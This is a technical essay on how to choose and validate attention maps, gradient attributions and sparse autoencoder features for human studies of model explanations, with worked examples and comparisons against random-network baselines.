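Bastings and Filippova (2020) ask in their paper's title why anyone should use attention as an explanation when saliency methods, such as gradient attribution, exist. Attention is hard to justify if the aim is to show participants which words mattered for a prediction. A gradient takes in the whole path from a word to a chosen output, including the layers after the attention, while an attention weight describes one step on that path and is the same whichever output is chosen. Lopardo and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their formulas. Gradients are not a safe default, since some gradient-based maps look much the same for an untrained network as for a trained one, but they at least address which words mattered for the prediction.

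Attention maps are better suited to showing how the model moves information, because the weights are the exact numbers with which a head mixes its inputs. A low weight is also better evidence than a high one. If a position has weight 0.01 and a value vector of length 2, it contributed at most 0.02 through that head, whatever happened in later layers, though it may still have contributed a lot through other heads. Lopardo and colleagues cite several studies that found grammatical patterns in the attention of BERT and GPT-2. A researcher who notices a head that links verbs to their subjects can treat this as a hypothesis and test it by changing the weights and measuring the output. The map doesn't show why the head attends there. Finding out requires examining the queries and keys, or using other tools such as SAEs trained on the outputs of attention layers.

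Attention multiplied by its derivative is the best candidate for a comparison about which words led to a prediction. It should be computed for one named output and, in a transformer, with a version that covers all layers. It did best in both Chrysostomou and Aletras's single-word test and Liu and colleagues' violation test. However, it is partly a gradient method, so a good score would not show that the attention weights themselves had helped. To find that out, an experimenter should also include the derivative alone and the raw weights. Raw attention is worth including anyway because so many papers show it, but the caption should describe it as the weight each position received and not call the bright words reasons for the prediction.

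If participants are judging where a particular head gets its information, it is better to show them that head's map with each weight multiplied by the length of the transformed vector it applies to. The experimenter should fix the rule for choosing the head before looking at any maps, and should leave separators and other sinks visible, because hiding them and rescaling the rest would make a nearly inactive head look active. Such a map supports the claim that this head drew more from some positions than from others for this input, but not that the model gave its answer because of the brightest word.

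## Choosing and checking a gradient attribution

Gradient attributions are better suited than attention maps to showing which words mattered for a prediction. But an experimenter has to make several decisions to produce a gradient map, and each can change which words are bright. Some can even change a word from the colour for praise to the colour for criticism.

### The output and the baseline

Suppose a sentiment classifier has separate scores for praise and criticism, and slightly increasing the value for "film" would raise both equally. A map for either score highlights "film", but a map for the difference between the scores does not. Participants who have to predict the label need the map for the difference, because the difference decides the label. Choosing which output to explain is harder for an object detector, which outputs a class score and the coordinates of a box. The ODAM method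 merges the maps for all these outputs by taking the largest value at each point. Cui and Fan (2026) object in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* that merging changes only how the map looks, since each explanation still belongs to one output.

The experimenter must also decide whether to use derivatives at the input alone or to compare the input with a reference. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show why this matters with the function $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. It rises with slope 1 until $x=1$ and stays at 1 from there on. At $x=2$ the derivative is 0, so the plain gradient and gradient × input both give $x$ a score of 0, even though the output would drop from 1 to 0 if $x$ were 0. The function has saturated. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the derivative along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input:

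$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial F(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

With a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average slope is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. This equals $f(2)-f(0)$ because integrated gradients scores always add up to the difference between $f$ at the input and $f$ at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness.

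The score changes with the baseline. With a baseline of 0.5, the slope is 1 for a third of the path, so the score is 1.5 × 1/3 = 0.5. With a baseline of 1, the whole path is flat, so the score is 0. With a baseline of −1, the score is 2. None of these scores is wrong, since each compares the input with a different starting point.

In the film example, the choice of baseline can change the sign of a word's attribution. The table uses the same stand-in formula as before and varies which words are set to zero in the baseline.

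| Word | Gradient × input | IG, all words blank | IG, only "good" blank | IG, only "not" blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| film | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| was | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| not | −3.0 | −1.5 | 0 | −3.0 |
| good | −1.0 | 0.5 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Sum | −3.82 | −0.82 | −1.0 | −3.0 |

The word "good" counts as mild praise when the baseline is a blank sentence, but as criticism when the baseline is "The film was not" or when the method is gradient × input. A participant who sees only the coloured words can't tell which baseline the experimenter used, so the caption has to name it.

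Sundararajan and colleagues suggest using a black image as the baseline for image models and a vector of zeros for each word in text models. They recommend checking that the model's output at the baseline is close to zero, so that the attributions add up to nearly the whole output. Cui and Fan point out that a detector still produces boxes and class scores for a black image. They would keep the black image but treat its outputs as the reference, because finding an input that gives a desired output is almost impossible. A black baseline also gives every black pixel an attribution of 0, because the formula multiplies by $x_i-x_i'$, even if the model used that pixel to recognise a black cat.

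Reasonable attribution methods can disagree even when they use the same baseline. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients attributes the whole output to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller number along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley–Shubik method, which switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over the possible orders, attributes half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line partly because it treats interchangeable inputs alike and needs only 20 to 300 gradient evaluations, but they concede that the choice between the two answers in this example seems somewhat subjective.

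### From numbers to colours

An experimenter can reduce a word's many scores to one by adding them or by taking the length of the vector they form. Suppose the scores are (3, −3, 0.5) for "film" and (1, 1, 0) for "good". The sums are 0.5 and 2, which makes "good" brighter, but the lengths are 4.27 and 1.41, which makes "film" brighter. The sum keeps the sign and preserves completeness, while the length shows how strongly the output reacts to the word's vector in any direction. Experimenters should use the sum, with a colour for each sign, if they want participants to know whether a word counted for or against a label.

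Smoothing is meant to remove speckle. SmoothGrad, for instance, adds random noise to many copies of the input and averages their gradients. At $x=1.1$ in the saturation example, noise spread evenly between −0.3 and 0.3 puts a third of the copies on the slope, so the smoothed gradient is 0.33 instead of 0. At $x=2$, the same noise puts no copies on the slope, so the gradient stays at 0. Smoothing therefore measures something slightly different, the average gradient over a neighbourhood whose size the experimenter picks, and it doesn't replace a baseline.

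If the software scales the colours in each sentence to that sentence's largest score, a sentence with scores of 0.02 and 0.01 looks the same as one with scores of 2 and 1. Participants who compare the two will think the model reacted equally strongly to both. Using a fixed colour scale for the whole set avoids this but leaves some maps nearly blank.

People also misread colours that are technically correct. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed crowd workers heat maps over English and German sentences and asked how important particular words had been to the model, which the colours already indicated. They then fitted a statistical model to the ratings, allowing for curved relationships and differences between raters, and found that the ratings were also influenced by word length and other properties of the text unrelated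 to the score.

One correction used the fitted model to estimate how far readers would over- or underrate each word, then adjusted the colour to compensate. The other replaced the colours with bar charts. Each reduced the distortion from some factors, but neither removed it altogether.

Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) found in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* that marking adjacent words also changes a word's rating. The effect depended on whether the neighbour was to the left or right and whether the two words formed a phrase. The researchers question whether text explanations should keep scoring single words at all. For example, a reader may well judge "not good" as a unit, which is also how the stand-in formula treats it.

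These biases distort a comparison of methods least when every method uses the same sentences and the same display. A trial that shows gradients as coloured text and SAE features as bar charts would partly measure the difference between the displays. Even with the same sentences and display, the biases don't cancel out completely. If one method tends to give high scores to long words and another to short ones, readers will misjudge the two methods' scores in different ways.

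### Randomising the model

A map can look sensible without depending on what the model learned. An edge detector, which marks the outlines in a photograph, produces a neat picture of a bird without any classifier. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposes two tests for this. The first replaces the model's trained weights with random ones and compares the new map with the old. One version randomises the layers cumulatively, starting at the output, and another randomises only a single layer. For a linear model $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1,w_2)$, so the map has to change with the weights. The second test trains the same network on shuffled labels, which leaves it nothing real to learn about the classes.

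The 2024 review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* names guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM as methods found not to depend on the model's weights or training data. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals as the gradient passes back through the network, and the result tends to look sharper than a plain gradient, so human judges might easily prefer it.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of these tests depends on the data. If a photograph contains one object, there may be little else to highlight, whatever the model's weights are. The experiment used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one model to classify the digit and another to classify the shape. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that mattered for each model, and both produced different maps for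 a random network. These results gave no reason to prefer plain gradients, so the case against guided backpropagation is weaker than the method's reputation suggests. However, a method that passes only on specially built images still needs checking on the images participants will see.

Passing the weight randomisation test is also weak evidence that an attribution is right. A pattern of random colours computed from a checksum of the weights would pass, because it would change completely whenever the weights changed. Researchers sometimes read too much into the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised its image model layer by layer, found that the maps changed a lot, and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The result shows that the method isn't just detecting edges, but it can't show that the highlighted regions are the right ones.

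In a human trial, randomisation is most useful as a screening test before recruiting participants. If the maps from the trained and random networks look alike on the chosen inputs, ratings of those maps cannot measure understanding of the trained model.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they couldn't find an experiment that separated errors of the attribution method from errors of the model. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) showed that some of those axioms have a drawback. The theorems apply to methods that are complete and also linear, meaning that the attribution for a sum of two models is the sum of their attributions. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, have both properties. The theorems also require the class of possible models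 to be moderately rich, which neural networks easily satisfy.

Under these assumptions, someone who uses the scores to infer how the model behaves near an input can do no better than random guessing in the worst case. The rate of correctly detecting a behaviour and the rate of correctly ruling it out then add up to at most one, a total that random guessing also achieves. The results extend to practical tasks such as finding out whether a model relies on a spurious feature, or which change to an application would reverse a refusal.

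An example with one variable shows why. Three functions are all 0 at $x=0$ and 1 at $x=2$. The first is $x/2$, the second is the saturating function from before, and the third rises to 1.5 at $x=1.5$ and then falls. Integrated gradients gives $x$ a score of 1 for each, because completeness requires the score to equal the change in output between $x=0$ and $x=2$. But if $x$ increases slightly from 2, the output rises for the first function, stays the same for the second and falls for the third, so a participant can't use the score to predict the direction of the change.

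The plain gradient gives the answer to this question directly, with slopes of 0.5, 0 and −1. The theorems don't cover it because it isn't complete, but it has the saturation problem. The theorems also don't rule out success with simpler models, or when something else is known about the model. They concern the worst case, and how often trained networks resemble it has to be measured. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and, where possible, running the model directly on changed inputs. In the example, running it at 2 and 2.1 is enough to find the direction.

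In a simulatability test, participants may fail to predict the model's response to an edited sentence because integrated gradients doesn't contain the answer, in which case improving the display wouldn't help. The experimenter should use derivatives for questions about small changes and integrated gradients for questions about the total difference from a stated baseline.

### Transformers and hybrid maps

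Transformers pose additional problems for gradient attribution, and work from 2025 and 2026 has not settled on one remedy. Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2025), in *LibraGrad*, trace the poor performance of gradients in transformers to imbalances in how they flow backwards, which break a form of completeness that convolutional networks have naturally. They prune and rescale the backward paths without changing the model's predictions. *DAVE* addresses patterns that the architecture creates in pixel-level maps of vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and process them like words. Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, argue that gradients and input changes often fail to isolate what a patch's internal representation contributes, and propose intervening on the activations instead.

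Another approach is to combine gradients with attention. *LeGrad* uses the gradient with respect to the attention weights as the explanation, and Ali, Raza and colleagues (2026), in *FocusViT*, weight attention maps by class-specific gradients. The standard method of this kind is TransMM, which Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) introduced in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*. It starts with a matrix $R$ in which each position is relevant only to itself, and updates it at every layer:

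$$R\leftarrow\big(I+\mathbb{E}_h[(\nabla A\odot A)^+]\big)\,R$$

Here $A$ is a head's attention map, $\nabla A$ is the derivative of the target output with respect to each attention weight, and $\odot$ multiplies them entry by entry. The plus sign sets negative products to zero, $\mathbb{E}_h$ averages over the heads, and the identity matrix $I$ represents the part of each vector that bypasses the attention. The row of $R$ for the position that the classifier reads is the attribution map. Because of the plus sign, a patch that counts against the chosen class appears dark, like a patch that had no effect.

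Šula (2026), in *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, added SAE features to TransMM and called the result Feature-Gradient Attribution. For each patch, the method multiplies each SAE entry's activation by the derivative of the target output along that entry's direction, then sums the products. It compares this sum with the median across patches and converts it to a factor, for example between 0.1 and 10, that strengthens or weakens the attention to the patch before TransMM continues.

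Šula tested the maps by replacing patches with the image's average value. SaCo replaces groups of patches separately and checks whether groups with higher scores have larger effects. Faithfulness correlation takes random sets of 20 patches and compares each set's summed score with the change in the output when that set is replaced. Pixel flipping removes patches from the highest score down and measures how confident the model remains as they are removed, so a low value is better. In the shuffled version, each SAE entry has another entry's direction.

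| Images | Map | SaCo | Faithfulness correlation | Pixel flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | TransMM | 0.459 | 0.309 | 93.17 |
| | with SAE | 0.507 | 0.442 | 83.06 |
| | with shuffled SAE | 0.434 | 0.319 | 96.66 |
| Endoscopy | TransMM | 0.504 | 0.479 | 94.50 |
| | with SAE | 0.656 | 0.525 | 92.82 |
| | with shuffled SAE | 0.567 | 0.480 | 95.44 |
| ImageNet photographs | TransMM | 0.250 | 0.314 | 8.83 |
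| | with SAE | 0.337 | 0.358 | 8.52 |
| | with shuffled SAE | 0.242 | 0.250 | 9.70 |

The SAE version scores best in every column, and all its gains are statistically significant except the one in pixel flipping on endoscopy images. The size of the gains is less certain, because Šula's earlier project page, *Feature-Gradient Attribution* (2025), gives a SaCo of 0.727 for endoscopy, against 0.656 in the finished thesis. Stronger factors can also improve one measure but worsen another. In the supplement to the workshop version, *Faithful Attribution in Vision Transformers via Feature-Gradient Gating* (Šula, Lukasiewicz and Menzat, 2026), raising the maximum factor from 5 to 20 on ImageNet validation images improved SaCo from 0.384 to 0.426 but worsened pixel flipping from 8.139 to 8.515.

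Šula concludes from the shuffled version that the meaning of the SAE features is essential. This is doubtful, because the algebra in the workshop supplement shows that the summed score equals the gradient times the SAE's reconstruction of the activation vector. In the earlier SAE example, the activation was (1.2, 1.7) and the reconstruction was (1.2, 1.6), from a single entry with value 2 and direction (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient is (−1, −0.5), the score is −2.0. Without the SAE, the gradient times the original activation is −2.05. Shuffling the directions could change the reconstruction to (1.6, −1.2) and the score to −1.0. The shuffled maps may therefore be worse because the reconstruction is wrong, whatever the entries mean. A better test is to compare the unshuffled SAE maps with the gradient times the original activation, which the workshop version calls the Direct baseline.

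The SAE clearly adds a breakdown that a person can inspect. One entry responds to faces and lowers the scores of face patches when the class is "academic gown". An entry for fur raises scores for some dogs but wrongly lowers them for a giant panda. Other entries respond to edges or colour transitions and have no clear label. In one layer of the chest X-ray model, an average of 2,281 entries are active per patch, so any display has to leave out nearly all of them. Šula's evaluation involved no human participants, and the thesis does not establish whether doctors would find such explanations useful.

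Input attribution can also explain an SAE entry, with the entry's activation as the output. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, use it to find the image patches that cause an entry to activate. These often differ from the patches where the entry is active, because attention has already mixed information across the image. For example, an entry that seemed to respond to an open mouth also needed eyes and a nose. Inserting the patches found by attribution restored the activation better than inserting the most active ones.

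Attention shows how information moves through the layers, the gradient relates that movement to an output, and the SAE provides labels for the information. A study that only compares the three with each other can't show whether people understand more when they have two of them together. To test this, an experimenter could show one group the TransMM map, a second group the same map with labelled SAE features for the brightest patches, and a third group the map with labels taken from other images.

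## Choosing sparse autoencoder features and checking them against random ones

An SAE requires more choices than an attention map or a gradient map before anyone can rate it. The experimenter chooses one of many possible dictionaries, picks a few dozen of its thousands of features, and shows raters a handful of examples for each. Each of these choices can change the ratings even when the model stays the same. The experimenter also needs to compare high ratings with those for random features, because even an SAE trained on a network that has learned nothing can have features that look meaningful.

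### TopK, gated and JumpReLU variants

The L1 penalty in a standard SAE shrinks even the entries that are needed for the reconstruction. Suppose only one entry is active, its direction has length 1, and the dot product of the activation vector with that direction is $a$. The part of the loss that depends on the entry's value $z$ is $(a-z)^2+\lambda z$, which is smallest at $z=a-\lambda/2$. With $a=2$ and $\lambda=0.4$, the loss is smallest at a value of 1.8, although 2 would give a better reconstruction.

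A gated SAE avoids this shrinkage by using one part of the encoder to decide which entries are active and another to set their values. The penalty applies only to the on-or-off decision. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) describes the other common variants. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each entry and sets values below it to zero, with a penalty on the number of active entries instead of their size. A TopK SAE keeps only the K largest values for each input, and BatchTopK does the same across a batch of inputs.

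Suppose an encoder computes 2.0, 0.3 and 0.1 for three entries on one text, and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 on another. A standard SAE keeps all six values. TopK with K = 1 keeps 2.0 for the first text and 0.3 for the second, even though no entry matches the second text well. JumpReLU with thresholds of 0.5 keeps only the 2.0. All three variants could have the same strongest examples, but the weak activations that a rater sees would differ a lot.

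### Ratings by the researchers themselves

The researchers who train an SAE often rate its features themselves. Bricken and colleagues rated SAE features and single neurons by hand, without knowing which was which, and found the features much easier to interpret. The 2024 papers that introduced gated and JumpReLU SAEs also used manual ratings and reported that the new variants were about as interpretable as earlier ones.

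In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the outputs of attention layers, including all 12 layers of GPT-2 Small. Two of them collectively inspected 30 randomly chosen features per SAE. For each feature, they saw the 20 texts that activated it most, a random sample of weaker activations, the output words it promoted, and the earlier words and attention heads that contributed to it. They called a feature interpretable if they could find a clear explanation, which typically meant a pattern in all 20 top texts that also held for the weaker ones.

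By this standard, 80% of the GPT-2 Small features were interpretable on average, but the share depended heavily on the layer. In layer 4, 29 of 30 features passed, compared with only 18 of 30 in layer 8. The 95% confidence intervals, 83–99.9% and 41–77%, don't overlap, although these two layers have close to the highest and lowest scores of the 12. The lower score may partly reflect the raters' limits. Kissane and colleagues found mostly grammatical and single-word features in the early layers and more complex concepts in the middle ones, and they warn that raters might miss abstract features. Choosing layer 4 instead of layer 8 for a comparison with gradient maps would raise the SAE's score by 37 points.

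The two raters produced a single verdict per feature, so the study has no measure of agreement between them. They also knew the features came from their own SAEs, and they rated no neurons or random features for comparison. We therefore can't tell from the 80% how much the SAE contributed, since the same raters might have found a clear explanation for 20% of random features or for 60%.

### Which features enter the sample

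Kissane and colleagues also left out dead features, which they defined as those that never activated in 100,000 inputs. This is reasonable because a rater can't judge a feature without examples, but the percentage of interpretable features then covers only part of the dictionary. If 2,000 of a dictionary's 10,000 features are dead and 80% of the others are interpretable, the interpretable share of the whole dictionary is 64%. Dense features, which are active on a large share of all tokens, may have examples too varied to share a theme. Removing them also raises the score. An experimenter should set both exclusion rules before looking at any features and report how many each rule removed.

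Hand-picking has a larger effect. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) trained a dictionary of 8,192 entries on an aircraft classifier and kept the 100 with the highest average activation over their top 50 image patches. From these, Sharma chose eight that were visually interpretable and covered varied aircraft parts, and tested them only on those top 50 patches. Even among these eight, the entry for rear landing gear also responded to engines, and only on one type of aircraft. Selecting entries this way can show that a dictionary contains some recognisable features, but it doesn't show what the typical entry is like.

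Sampling features at random from the whole dictionary shows what share of them people can interpret. Attention maps and gradient attributions explain particular sentences, so for a comparison with them, sampling from the features active on those sentences makes more sense. This favours common features over rare ones, so the two samples can give different scores for the same SAE.

### What the strongest examples leave out

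If an entry is active on 10,000 tokens, a card with its 20 strongest examples shows 0.2% of them. A label that fits all 20 may be wrong for the other 9,980. The card also contains no texts that fit the label but leave the entry inactive.

Kissane and colleagues checked for both problems in a feature that helps a small model predict the word "board". In "blackboard: shared black", the feature is active on the second "black" because "board" followed the first one. They wrote a rule to find such cases automatically. At high activations, the feature matched the rule closely, but some of its weakest activations had nothing to do with "board". They also found 68 places in a million tokens where the rule applied but the feature was inactive. They read all 68 and concluded that "board" was clearly the wrong prediction there, often because the text made another word more likely. The rule was too broad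 in these cases, and the feature was correctly inactive.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for the same kind of gap in thousands of features. For each feature, they collected 15 short texts that activate it, including ten from among its strongest activations, and asked a language model to write ten similar texts. They gave the model only these examples and no description of the feature, so a bad description couldn't distort the results. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

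In a JumpReLU dictionary with about a million entries, trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B, most features scored well. But of the 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) activated on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 (2%) on a fifth or fewer. Tian and colleagues call these "many" interpretable features, although the share is small. Still, a high score for the examples does not guarantee that the feature covers the concept they suggest.

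The language model could also have caused low sensitivity by writing unsuitable texts. To check this, human annotators, including at least one of the authors, judged 102 texts without knowing where each came from. They compared each text with several examples that had activated a feature.

| Source of the text | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Written for the feature, but failed to activate it | 62 | 79% indistinguishable from the examples |
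| Real text that activated the feature | 24 | 83% indistinguishable |
| Written for a different feature | 16 | all unrelated or only weakly related |

The failed texts therefore looked right to people. The feature may be defective, or it may respond to something narrower that the annotators overlooked, as with the 68 cases of "board". Either way, a participant in a human trial who names the broader concept will expect the feature to be active where it isn't.

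Feature absorption is one known cause of such gaps. Suppose a dictionary has one entry for mathematics and another for algebra. Activating both on a text about algebra incurs a larger sparsity penalty than activating the algebra entry alone, so training may leave the mathematics entry inactive on such texts. A rater who sees only texts that activate the mathematics entry will not see that it misses texts about algebra.

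### Dictionary size and sparsity

Larger dictionaries have more room for such specialised entries. Among the JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Tian and colleagues measured an average sensitivity of 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 entries and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. Larger dictionaries also had lower sensitivity in all seven SAE variants they compared. At a given size, SAEs that allowed more active entries per token had slightly higher sensitivity. Standard SAEs did worst on Gemma and were among the worst on another model, so good results for newer variants may not apply to standard SAEs.

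These averages cover only part of each dictionary, because Tian and colleagues excluded features that were too rare to provide 15 examples in two million tokens and those that often stopped activating when the text around the active word was cut short. The two rules removed 51% of features from the JumpReLU SAEs with 65,000 entries and 79% from those with a million. This biased the sample towards common, simple features, although the effect of dictionary size persisted when the team controlled for how often a feature was active.

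Wider dictionaries usually improve both the reconstruction and the automated interpretability score, so an experimenter who picks the dictionary with the best-looking examples may end up with less sensitive features. Klotz and colleagues found a related conflict in image models. For TopK SAEs trained on bird photographs, the entries' statistical match with human annotations improved up to a dictionary size of 2,048, but their response to controlled changes in the images peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. It is better to fix the size and sparsity in advance, or to test two or three settings and report them all.

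### Where a feature is active and what activated it

Raters usually see the place where a feature is most active highlighted in bright colour, and tend to look for its meaning there. This can mislead them. In one picture, an image feature that Han and colleagues call "Despair" was most active on a patch of background floor, although the evidence came from spilled pills elsewhere in the image. The feature activated only when such pills appeared together with a frowning face.

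Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 features of each layer by hand and counted those whose most active patches didn't match the patches that caused the activation. They found few in the early layers, but about 14% in layer 22. The count relies on their own judgement and comes from one image model, but the problem also affects text. For example, the "board" feature is active on "black", and the word alone doesn't explain why.

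A feature card can show an attribution map for the feature next to its activations, similar to the source words that Kissane and colleagues showed their raters. A good score would then reflect both the SAE and the attribution method, so a separate group of raters should see the card without the map.

### Features from networks that have learned nothing

Even a careful sample of features needs a comparison, because people and language models are good at finding themes in text. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. In one copy, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In another, they kept the trained word vectors and randomised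 the rest. In a third, they used the model's weights from before training.

A language model used examples to describe 100 features per SAE. It then used each description to judge whether marked words in other texts activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. In smaller models, the trained networks scored higher. This fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, whose automated scores clearly separated trained one-layer transformers from random ones.

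The random networks did well partly because the text itself has structure. A word such as "watermelon" enters the network as the same vector each time, and random weights turn it into another vector that also stays much the same. An SAE can devote an entry to this vector. The label "watermelon" is then correct, even though the network has learned nothing about watermelons. When Heap and colleagues ran a control that gave every occurrence of a word fresh random numbers, the scores were close to chance, which confirmed that consistent word vectors matter.

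Heap and colleagues also offer a more general explanation. Suppose an input vector is a sum of a few directions out of many, $x=Dz$, where most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx=(WD)z$. This changes the directions but not the sparse code $z$, so an SAE can recover $z$ from the output as well. In further experiments, small random networks seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which of these effects matters most in transformers.

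A random network can therefore score highly without fooling the judges, because any consistent pattern raises the score, including one the network merely passed on from its input. To credit a feature to training, an experimenter has to show something the random network lacks. Heap and colleagues found one candidate by measuring how widely a feature's activation spreads over different words. The spread grew in later layers of trained networks, while features in random networks still responded to only one or a few words. Experimenters could show participants examples in which the active words all differ and ask whether a common theme remains. A feature for negated praise could pass that test, but a feature for a single word would fail it.

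Heap and colleagues accept that SAEs may well capture more from trained networks than from random ones, and object only to using average scores as proof. They also discuss a contrary result by Karvonen and colleagues, who found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from transformers trained on chess than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, need not be rare, so the input lacks the sparse structure of language. If they are right, how well SAEs score on a random network depends on the data, and a trial on text needs its own random network for comparison.

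### Dictionaries that are partly random

Another kind of baseline keeps the trained network and randomises part of the SAE. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tests this with several SAE variants, mainly on Gemma 2 2B. The frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions throughout training. The soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move, but keeps its cosine similarity with the starting direction at 0.8 or higher. The frozen encoder keeps the random weights that determine what activates each entry, so training changes only the thresholds and the decoder.

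For 200 features per SAE, a language model used each feature's description to tell texts that activate the feature from texts that don't, where chance is 0.5. BatchTopK SAEs scored 0.90 when fully trained and 0.88 with a soft-frozen decoder. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that high scores do not prove that the features are meaningful, but stress that they are criticising the evaluation, not SAEs themselves.

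The soft-frozen decoder is a weak control, however. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 to a useful direction at right angles to that starting point. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so training has changed the dictionary considerably. More importantly, the encoder is trained without this constraint, and it determines which texts activate an entry and are therefore shown to the judge.

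The frozen encoder is a better test of the examples, and it did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7. But 30% of a 73,728-entry dictionary is roughly 22,000 features, more than enough to fill any hand-picked display. Korznikov and colleagues also found features with clear themes among its best examples. This is a strong reason to sample at random and to treat the placebo's features exactly like the real ones.

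The baselines remove different things, and each suits a different claim:

| Baseline | What is random | What can still produce a theme |
|---|---|---|
| SAE on a random network | The language model's weights | Word identity and other structure in the text |
| Frozen decoder | The dictionary's directions | The trained model and a trained encoder |
| Frozen encoder | The weights that decide what activates an entry | The trained model's activations, and learned thresholds |
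| Untrained SAE | The whole SAE | The trained model's activations |

If the claim is that SAE features reveal what a model has learned, the comparison should include an SAE trained on a random network. If the claim is that training the SAE helps people find patterns in a model's activations, a frozen encoder or an untrained SAE is a better baseline. A frozen decoder is useful for testing whether the directions matter, which participants can't judge from examples alone.

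### Checking features against human annotations

Some measures do separate trained from untrained SAEs. Klotz and colleagues used photographs in which people had already marked attributes, such as a bird's striped belly, or the objects present. For each attribute, they looked for the SAE entry, or combination of up to three entries, whose activity best matched the human marks. Combinations help because an SAE may split an attribute across entries, such as one for stripes and another for bellies.

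A match can still be accidental. If birds with striped bellies usually sit on branches, an entry for branches will match the striped-belly attribute. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in a single attribute, and removed failed edits by hand. Suppose stripes replace a plain belly in 100 pairs. The entries matched to stripes switch on in 70 pairs and off in 10, for an average change of 0.6. Those matched to plain bellies switch on in 10 and off in 50, for an average change of −0.4. The perturbation score is the difference, 0.6 − (−0.4) = 1.0. An entry for branches would add nothing to this score, because the branch is in both pictures.

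They compared trained SAEs with an untrained TopK SAE and with random activations. The matching score dropped clearly in both cases, and the perturbation score fell to nearly zero. Of the measures tested, only these two reliably distinguished trained from untrained SAEs. A common measure of whether an entry responds to similar images hardly changed, and a measure of how well the SAE preserves similarities between images was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

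This is better evidence than a high score for examples, but Klotz and colleagues designed the two measures that passed, and the dictionaries had at most 4,096 entries. Larger untrained dictionaries match more attributes by chance, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the untrained score when comparing sizes. An entry for something that nobody annotated gets no credit, however clear it is to people. The measures are useful for checking an SAE before recruiting participants, but they don't show whether participants will understand its features.

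In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) found that established measures for image SAEs correlated neither with one another nor with an automated interpretability score that the team had validated in a user study. An experimenter who uses one of these measures to choose among SAEs may therefore be choosing almost at random as far as human understanding is concerned.

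### Different seeds, different features

Random starting values affect SAEs as well as attention maps. Korznikov and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose (2025), who found that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features when only the random seed changes. One reason is that many dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations about equally well.

An experiment with artificial data shows that an SAE can reconstruct its input well without finding the directions that make it up. Korznikov and colleagues built vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active in each vector, and gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all directions were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but came close to only 3 of the 3,200 directions, while a TopK SAE found 99.9% of them. When some directions were much more common than others,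 as is likely in real text, TopK found 43% and the other three variants found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. The artificial directions were active independently of one another, which is unrealistic, and the test did not include the standard SAE.

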